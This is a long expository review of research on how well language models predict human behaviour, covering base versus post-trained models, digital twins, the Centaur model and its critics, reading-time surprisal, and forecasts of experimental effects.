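The five models in that study are now old, and all had gone through post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and compared assistants with their base models. To do this, they assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word.

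The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the response each person actually made. If that probability is p, the penalty is the *negative log-likelihood*, −ln p. A model that gave the person's response a 50% chance gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 10% gets 2.30. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%. Many of the experiments allowed more than two responses, which makes a high probability harder to reach.

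Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues express the gap as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these gaps are very small.

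The average gap between base models and their instruction-following versions has grown in Alibaba's Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

One possible explanation is that people answer somewhat randomly and assistants do not reproduce this randomness. Suppose a person presses the left key 70% of the time. A base model that gives "left" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. An assistant that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.39, because the other 30% of presses each incur a large penalty. Both models still rate "left" as the most likely answer, so both are right 70% of the time.

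In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models named the person's response less often than base models did. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this result, because training had also changed which answer the models favoured. Making assistants answer more randomly might lower their penalties, but it wouldn't correct which answer they favour.

The assistants did worse when tested in their usual chat format than without it, so the lack of that format doesn't explain their disadvantage. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and mistakes from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. That would fit the excess rationality in the gambling study. Further training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting people, since Centaur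 improved even on experiments outside its training data.

All the models in this comparison came from openly available families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), for which researchers can obtain both versions, so the results don't directly measure the best-known commercial assistants. But they suggest that most researchers who simulate people are using the less suitable kind of model, an ordinary chatbot.

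### How much human data a model replaces

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose the *equivalent sample size*, a measure researchers can use to decide whether to use a model's forecasts or collect data. A correlation or a penalty isn't enough to make that decision. They train an ordinary statistical program on data from more and more people until it predicts as well as the language model. The equivalent sample size is the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM), where e(N) is the program's average error after training on N people and e(LLM) is the language model's error.

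One study tested GPT-4 on a long-running American household survey. Each prompt described one person, such as a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee with one child, 14 years of education and a job in engineering, and asked whether the person owned or rented their home. The respondents' answers came from a 2021 round of the survey that became available in October 2024, well after the stated end of GPT-4's training data in April 2023. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorised them.

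| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size (lower bound from each of two programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | 590 and 676 people |
| Drinking alcohol | 40% wrong | 41 and 59 people |
| Hourly wage | about $12.50 | 17 and 20 people |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 person |

Without seeing any of the survey answers, GPT-4 predicted home ownership as well as a program with data on around 600 households. The household figure is a lower bound at the 95% confidence level, so the true number could be higher.

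A raw error rate can mislead when most people give the same answer. GPT-4 was right about smoking slightly more often than about home ownership, yet there was no evidence that it predicted smoking better than a program that takes one random person's answer and predicts it for everybody. Because smokers are a minority, even that program is usually right. If 12% of people smoke, its average error is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or 21%.

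The measure depends on the comparison program, the prompt and the language model, and a model newer than GPT-4 might predict wages or smoking better. It also doesn't show how well a model could predict one particular person. GPT-4 can correctly predict that most married engineers with children own their homes, but it can't distinguish between two engineers with the same description.

### Digital twins of real people

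Developers of *digital twins* try to solve this by giving a language model much more information about one real person, then having it answer new questions as that person would. In an early study with encouraging results, Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of more than 1,000 people, mainly from two-hour interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins with both interview and survey data reproduced people's answers to a large American social survey 86% as often as the people themselves did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83% for twins with only the interview and 74% for twins with only demographic facts, so the interviews clearly helped. The twins with interviews scored 80% on a personality test and 66% on economic games.

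A second project, Twin-2K-500, published the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions each. Its twins were 71.7% accurate on questions held back from the model. People matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the twins reached about 88% of the human benchmark. That benchmark is a sensible ceiling, since nobody should expect a twin to match a person's answers more often than that person does.

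Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies had 1,784 human participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, identifies the model as GPT-4.1. Gupta (2026) covered the findings for Science News in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

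The researchers calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each question, they also checked whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
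|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers about personality, thinking and money did not make its predictions significantly more accurate than giving it 14 facts such as age, income and political party. It was almost as accurate with no personal information at all. Random answers scored 0.629, so a score of 0.748 is only 0.119 above chance.

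Accuracy measures how close predictions are to people's actual answers, while correlation measures how closely predictions rise and fall with those answers, so a program can score higher than another on one and lower on the other. Suppose half of a group answers 3 on the seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. A program that predicts 4 for everybody has an accuracy of 0.833, though it doesn't distinguish between the two halves. Another program predicts 5 for the first half and 7 for the second. Its accuracy is 0.667, but it ranks everyone correctly and has a correlation of 1.

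The twins predicted people's average answers with mixed success. For a typical question, their average was 0.35 standard deviations away from people's, which Peng and colleagues point out is about as close as one would get by asking ten randomly chosen people. That may be good enough for a quick, inexpensive pilot study. But the two averages differed by a statistically significant amount for 105 of the 164 outcomes, and running more twins wouldn't remove the difference, because the twins share the same bias.

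The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاول صنع «نسخة رقمية» من الإنسان... فماذا حدث؟*, an Arabic news report on the study. A company that used the twins to estimate how many customers would strongly dislike a product would probably get too low a number, even if their average answer was right.

The correlation of about 0.20 is the most direct evidence about individuals. Its square is 0.04, so for a typical question the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people. The answers do contain some information about the person, since the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly higher with the full record than with demographic facts alone.

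Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person rather than across people for each question. Suppose a survey asks Maria whether she loves her children and whether she approves of burglary. Almost anyone would answer yes and then no, so a program with no information about Maria can achieve a high correlation across her answers. This way of calculating correlations doesn't account for the gain from interviews in their study, because accuracy improved too. However, Peng and colleagues note that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already covered the survey's topics. Peng and colleagues used new material in their own studies, and a person's earlier answers may be less informative about it.

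Other studies also find that personal information improves predictions less than one might hope. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers to the start of the Psych-201 transcripts, and the effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02. This was a demanding test because each transcript already contained the person's earlier responses from the same session. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires for particular people, and their answers often stayed close to what one would predict for the general population. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

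At least one study has tested newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to predict the held-back answers of 100 people. They reorganised each person's record into background, ways of making decisions, and ways of evaluating things. Compared with giving the models the raw answers, this raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 for GPT-5.4-mini. The gains are statistically reliable but small, and neither model is the largest of its generation.

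The twins' errors may come less from the models than from the records. Five hundred answers about Maria's personality and spending may not contain enough information to predict whether she will share a particular article, in which case no forecaster could do much better. Researchers could test this by giving the same records to a human forecaster, or by training an ordinary statistical program on some participants' records and new answers and testing it on the rest. If either predicted clearly better than the twins, the language model would be missing something in the records.

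## Whether predicting behaviour shows the same mechanism

A program could predict people's choices very well without reaching them the way people do. Much of the recent argument about this concerns Centaur, one of the four models in the test with reworded moral scenarios. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes Centaur as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can put into words.

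### Building and testing Centaur

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains transcripts from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In one experiment, participants learn a rule for sorting shapes into two categories, and the transcript lists each shape, the key the participant pressed and the correct category.

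The researchers then *fine-tuned* Llama on these transcripts, meaning they trained the existing model further on a narrower kind of data. They kept Llama's original internal numbers fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones. The training counted only Centaur's errors in predicting participants' responses, not its errors in predicting the instructions or the shapes.

They held back 10% of the participants for testing, and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology. Many of these specialised models spell out a hypothesis about a mental process. The Rescorla–Wagner model, for example, describes how people learn what an option is worth. After a reward r, it changes the estimated value V of the chosen option to

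V + α(r − V),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a slot machine has an estimated value of 0.5 and pays out 1, and α is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.6. The model then converts these values into probabilities of choosing each machine.

The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. One was a new version of the *two-step task*. In the Psych-101 version, people choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, they choose an alien who may give them treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The figures below are average negative log-likelihoods, the same penalty as for Psych-201, so lower is better.

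| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants, Centaur typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

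The comparison favours Centaur somewhat. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters, such as α, for all the participants in an experiment, whereas psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust to someone who learns slowly or answers erratically, which may explain part of its lead.

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say the next step is to translate the model into such a theory.

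### Same behaviour, different mechanism

The main objection is that Centaur's tests mostly compare its outputs with people's, and many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a good fit does not identify the mechanism behind it. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but nobody learns how a bird's wing works by studying a jet engine. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *ascription fallacy* for the mistake of explaining an AI system's outputs by the mechanism that produces similar outputs in people.

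It is hard to deny that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but this is a weaker objection as the range of behaviour grows. For example, a jet and a sparrow can both fly, but only the sparrow can land on a twig. In principle, enough varied tests could rule out most of the alternatives to a human mechanism.

Da Pelo and colleagues' more important point here is that Centaur was trained to match human responses, so one would expect it to match them whatever its internal mechanism. A fine-tuned network would probably predict new participants in familiar experiments well whether it shared the human mechanism or had picked up other regularities, so this result barely favours either explanation. The result on logical reasoning is more informative because Psych-101 contained no such experiments, although Llama's earlier training data presumably included a good deal about logic.

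Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. A real theory rules out some possible behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think the same training method could fit data from imaginary people whose memories did exactly that. If Centaur made a bad prediction, it would be unclear whether the fault lay in the data, the training method or any of the model's 70 billion parameters, so the error would not refute any particular claim about the mind.

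This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a theory, but it leaves open whether the trained network happens to work as people do in some respects. The Othello network could also have learned a different game from different data, but it still formed a representation of the Othello board.

Da Pelo and colleagues try to assess the mechanism directly, using the two-step task. They derive several requirements from theories of human learning. The system should update its estimates after each reward, plan using the odds of reaching each planet, and remember its first choice until the outcome. Like people, it should also be able to hold only about three or four items in memory. Centaur gets credit only for remembering its first choice, which carries a sixth of the total weight.

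Two of these marks are debatable. Centaur gets no credit for learning from rewards because its weights stay fixed during the task, but a network can keep a running estimate in its activity as it reads, as the taxi network did with its position. Because nothing in Centaur's design explicitly represents the odds, Da Pelo and colleagues also conclude that it doesn't plan. But the taxi network's design contained no map either, and researchers found one by probing the network. The mark for memory limits is better supported, since Centaur can look back over a whole transcript of up to about 32,000 tokens.

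### Removing the task

A model may predict people's choices with a simple shortcut rather than a human mechanism. Someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row may well press it again, and a program can use this pattern without knowing what the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat specialised models even without being given a psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the history of choices was removed.

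Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In one, participants see trees with more or fewer leaves and branches, and decide whether to plant them in one of two gardens. The researchers changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.
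- They replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained.

When only the choices were left, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. With no instructions, or with the false order, it beat them on all four. It predicted people better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information missing from those versions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

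The false order is weak evidence for this. Centaur was trained to predict which keys participants pressed, not to follow instructions itself. If a transcript opens with an order to always answer J and then shows someone who often presses another key, it is reasonable to conclude that this person is ignoring the order. Removing the instructions is also a small change, because the rest of the text still reports how many points each tree earned or would have earned, and a human reader could work out much of the task from that. The result with choices alone is a more serious problem. On at least two tasks, a program can beat the specialised models without any information about the task, so beating them doesn't show that Centaur processes that information.

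Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that results from four tasks do not refute the wider programme, but that Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not answer Live Science's questions before publication. Their case therefore rests mainly on the original paper, which includes tests on unfamiliar experiments that Liu and Ding did not address.

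The evidence against a pure shortcut comes from smaller models. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters each, on Psych-101. They then replaced what participants saw, and the feedback they received, with generic placeholders, but kept the layout of the text and the choices. A model that relied only on the layout and choices should have lost very little. Across 27 experiments, the models instead lost 75.7% of the information they had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance.

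Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the trials in two experiments. This changed the models' results only in the experiment where the order depended on a participant's earlier responses, not in the one where the trials were independent.

These tests used models other than Centaur, but with the same training data and much the same training. The findings don't contradict those of Xie and Zhu, because a model can use the content of a task when it is available and still predict fairly well from past choices when it isn't. A model can also use the same information as people without using it in the same way. Oh and Gobet write that these models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people are in an experiment, so that psychologists can see how much room a proper theory has to improve.

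On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 models trained on Psych-101 beat the best model tested without that training.

### Letting Centaur make its own choices

All the penalties above come from predicting one response at a time, given the person's real choices up to that point. This method can hide serious faults. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds, choosing the left one for the first 55 and the right one for the rest. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the same program plays by itself, it repeats its own previous choice every round and never switches machines.

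Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play alone by feeding its own choices back to it. In one task, the left machine paid out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the odds reversed after round 50. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when it played alone. In some runs it stayed with the left machine throughout. The comparison data came from a simulated learner using the Rescorla–Wagner formula, so this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur with real people.

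A second task is the *horizon task*, in which people make four instructed choices between two machines, then either one or six free choices. With six free choices, they more often try the machine they know less about, because they will have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect when it played alone. Binz and colleagues reported the opposite on the same task, with a human-like level of exploration and an average reward of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. The disagreement about exploration remains unresolved, and the fact that different sequences of choices can earn similar rewards doesn't explain it.

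Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out the current rule from feedback. When the rule changes without warning, some people keep using the old one, and others find the new one but then stop following it. Centaur made far more errors of both kinds than people did.

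*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple experimental manipulations and absurd instructions make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways, and attributes this to the model's lack of basic human constraints. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

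### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict the activity of each brain region in 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and region, they fitted a separate linear formula to two blocks of brain scans and tested it on a third. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's in every layer of the network. In a second study, with five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer.

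Orr and colleagues think this measures something less than a shared mechanism. A person's brain and a network that follows the same game must both register whether the last choice was rewarded. A regression can link the two on that basis, even if they use that information quite differently. Da Pelo and colleagues report that text-based systems with no fine-tuning on the task also reached high similarity to the brain data. This shows that high similarity is easy to obtain, but because they did not decode those systems' internal activity, it does not show that Centaur's similarity is meaningless. Fine-tuning seems to have added some information relevant to the brain, but the regression can't be used to tell whether Centaur uses it as people do.

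### Explanation without the parts

One reply to all of these critics is that a model can be useful without sharing human mechanisms. *Functionalism*, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960, defines a mental state by its role rather than by what it is made of. On this view, a silicon system could in principle have the same mental states as a person. But a state's role includes its relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs, so matching outputs is not enough even for a functionalist of Putnam's kind.

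The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction between three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry out those steps. Two people can add up the same bill, one from the top and the other from the bottom. A model of addition describes both correctly at the first level, whichever order it uses. Centaur might similarly capture the problem people are trying to solve in a task while following different steps.

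A model can also be useful without explaining anything. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape without modelling how it folds. They accept that a simulator of people could be useful in the same way, but they object that Centaur does not yet behave enough like people when it runs on its own.

Centaur doesn't itself explain behaviour, but Binz and colleagues used it to improve an explanation. People in an experiment chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable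 expert against the majority, so they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit that penalises complicated models, where lower is better, the score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

The explanation is the short formula, which anyone can read and test. The researchers used Centaur only to guide their search for it. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further by developing theories from Centaur's simulated choices, and some of those theories also held for people. The task was close to one in Centaur's training data, gave no feedback, and had independent trials. The paper recommends using human participants when an experiment is far from Centaur's training data.

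### Better at text, worse at reading times

Reading provides an unusually clear case in which better prediction makes a model less like people. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*,

−log₂ P(word | the words before it).

After "Maria boiled the kettle to make some", a model might give "tea" a probability of 50%, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. If it gives "glue" a probability of 1 in 1,024, the surprisal is 10 bits. Surprisal is the penalty from the table above in different units. People tend to spend longer reading words with higher surprisal. Researchers measure reading time by tracking people's eyes or having them press a key to reveal each word.

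If readers predicted words the way language models do, models that predict text better should also predict reading times better. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, found that within each of two model families, GPT-Neo and OPT, the larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. In particular, the larger models underestimated how long people took to read names.

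Oh and Schuler propose that larger models memorise more of their training text. A model trained on thousands of mentions of an obscure politician's name can predict it easily, while most readers slow down. A follow-up by Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found that the effect was strongest for rare words, which larger models predict too well. Memory for the passage may also matter. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, improved the fit to reading times by restricting how much of the preceding text a model could use. These models are several generations old, but the proposed causes, more training text and better access to context, have if anything grown stronger since.

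Larger models become more human-like on some tasks. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, and found that larger and newer models came closer to people's average judgements. On the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's averages (R² = 0.59), while the averages from one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Scale seems to make models more human-like when a task requires knowledge that people have, and less human-like when people's responses depend on what they don't know or can't remember.

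### Evidence of a shared mechanism

The reading results suggest testing whether models share human limits as well as human successes, for example by checking whether they make the same errors as people under the same manipulations. In the card-sorting test, a model would have to keep to the old rule about as often as people do, and that rate would have to change as people's does when an experimenter makes the feedback more or less clear. The rewording test was of this kind, and Centaur's ratings changed less than people's.

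People and models must also do the same task for the comparison to be valid. Orr and colleagues note that participants in many Psych-101 experiments saw pictures or colours on a screen, while Centaur read a description. Nobody has given people the text versions to check whether they behave as they did with the originals.

Limits on memory and time are another source of evidence. Binz and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when Centaur's predictions were less certain, and that Centaur's uncertainty tracked response times better than that of Llama or the specialised models. This shows that Centaur's uncertainty reflects which choices people find difficult, but not that those choices take Centaur more processing, because the network does about the same amount of computation for every token. Similarly, if engineers capped a model's memory at four items, finding that it could store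 only four would be weak evidence that its memory works like a person's. The cap would become informative if it also reproduced human errors that the engineers hadn't aimed for.

Stricter tests can examine how behaviour changes under mental load or after damage. In the two-step task, people choose between a red and a blue spaceship, each of which usually flies to a different planet. Sometimes the red ship happens to fly to the blue ship's usual planet and the trip earns a reward. Someone who repeats whatever worked then takes the red ship again, while someone who plans takes the blue one, because it is more likely to reach that planet. When people have to hold other information in mind, they plan less and more often repeat what worked. A model with a similar mechanism should shift in the same direction when given a second task, even if its training data contained no such experiment.

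Damage to the frontal lobes often makes people keep using the old rule in the card-sorting test after the rule has changed. Researchers could disable different parts of a network and check whether disabling any of them causes this error while leaving other abilities intact. Centaur was trained to match healthy people's choices, not the errors people make after brain damage, so a match here would be much harder to attribute to the training target.

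## Whether models predict what an intervention will change

A language model that doesn't share the human mechanism could still be useful if it correctly predicted what a message or policy would change. Governments, charities and companies often need such predictions. They can use an ordinary survey to find out how many people support a petrol tax, but not which of ten leaflets would raise that support.

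A simulation that matches people's answers fairly closely can still get this wrong, because its errors with and without the message can cancel or add up. In the earlier example, a message about air quality raised average support for the tax from 60 to 64. Suppose three simulations are each off by exactly 5 points on both averages:

| | No message | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 64 | +4 |
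| Simulation A | 65 | 69 | +4 |
| Simulation B | 55 | 69 | +14 |
| Simulation C | 65 | 59 | −6 |

A simulation's error on the effect is e₁ − e₀, where e₀ is its error without the message and e₁ is its error with the message. Simulation A is too high by the same amount both times, so it gets the effect exactly right. B predicts an effect more than three times the actual one, and C predicts that the message will backfire.

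The problem is worse when researchers check individual answers. Suppose half of the public would rate the tax at 35 and the other half at 85, and the message adds 4 points to everyone's rating. One program predicts 60 for everyone, with or without the message. Another predicts 60 for people who haven't read the message and 64 for people who have. Both programs are off by an average of 25 points, among people who have read the message and among people who haven't, even though only the second predicts the effect. People differ from each other far more than a typical message changes them, so a program's error on individual answers mostly reflects how well it predicts those differences.

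### Predicting the results of survey experiments

The best-known evidence that models can predict effects comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, which means they recorded their plans in advance. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 profiles of invented Americans and the text that real participants had read, and asked how each person would answer. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would with real participants.

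In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work with a slightly different set of data, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were at least as accurate as the forecasts of human participants. Memorization can't explain the result, because the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff.

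However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, says the predicted effects were around twice the real ones. Human forecasters also tend to overestimate effect sizes, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still contain this kind of error. If a model predicts an effect of 8 points when the real effect is 4, it is as far off as if it had predicted no effect. Someone who knew that the model always doubles effects could halve its predictions, but to learn this they would need results from real experiments similar to the one they are planning.

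GPT-4's predictions had lower correlations with the 606 effects in a second set of studies, 15 *megastudies* that each tested many interventions side by side, though the correlations were still comparable to those of expert forecasters. The interventions in a megastudy often share a goal, so predicting how their effects differ may be harder than predicting effects across 70 unrelated surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 experiments conducted in everyday settings, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

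There is also evidence that simulations find effects where there are none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cui and colleagues used simulations to replicate 156 experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, meaning that the effect had the same direction and was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance). But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result in its simulation would be no evidence that the effect exists. Simulated people also tend to vary less than real ones, so small differences more easily pass a significance test.

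### Forecasts from newer models

GPT-4 predicted the effects in one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions much better than GPT-3.5 did. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts.

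*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested much newer models. Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, gave the models researchers' registered plans for their studies and asked them to forecast the effects directly rather than simulate participants. One question asked how much a change in an online shop's pricing would alter the probability that a visitor buys something. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only studies whose results first appeared after the end of each model's training data.

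She measured effects in standard deviations. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, had a median error of 0.053. If people's ratings of the petrol tax had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be an error of about 1.3 points.

Most of the real effects were also small, so this error is hard to interpret without a comparison. The table gives the average squared error on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The right-hand column uses the 538 questions for which Vivalt could subtract the part of the error caused by chance in the studies.

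| Forecast | Squared error | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect, or 62% lower after the correction for chance. The newer models' forecasts were also much closer to the right scale than GPT-4's were in the survey experiments. The line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 would be ideal. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

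When Vivalt asked the models to report any results they remembered, they reported none for the papers in her sample, although they did for some papers she had already excluded. Their forecasts still beat the average of the other papers after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best predicted, so a few leaked results are unlikely to explain their success. But the sample is selective, because she used studies with detailed plans and could match only a minority of her original questions to a published result closely enough to score them. Researchers also tend to test interventions they expect to work, and a detailed plan often gives their reasons.

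Vivalt's results are good evidence that current models can predict the effects of interventions, but weaker evidence about how they do it. A model that has read thousands of reports of trials may have learned how large the effects of cash payments or reminder letters usually are. It could then forecast the results of a new trial without working out what any recipient would think.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

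Li and Ji tested whether simulations that reproduce people's answers more accurately also predict effects more accurately. Their main data came from an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of 11 interventions on climate change, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. They measured action by letting participants do some work to have up to eight trees planted.

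Li and Ji gave three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant that included their age, country, education, household possessions, politics, and their estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. If the participant had received an intervention, the models also received its text. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two ordinary regressions, which are formulas that predict an answer from the same kind of information.

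They put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured the average error in points:

| | Error on individual answers | Error on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, examples from similar people | 22.8 to 25.0 | worse in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models, theory of environmental behaviour | mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

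The language models' average error was only 7% larger than that of the regressions when predicting individual answers, but more than twice as large when predicting effects. An organisation that checked only the individual answers would have concluded that the models were nearly as good as regressions fitted to real data.

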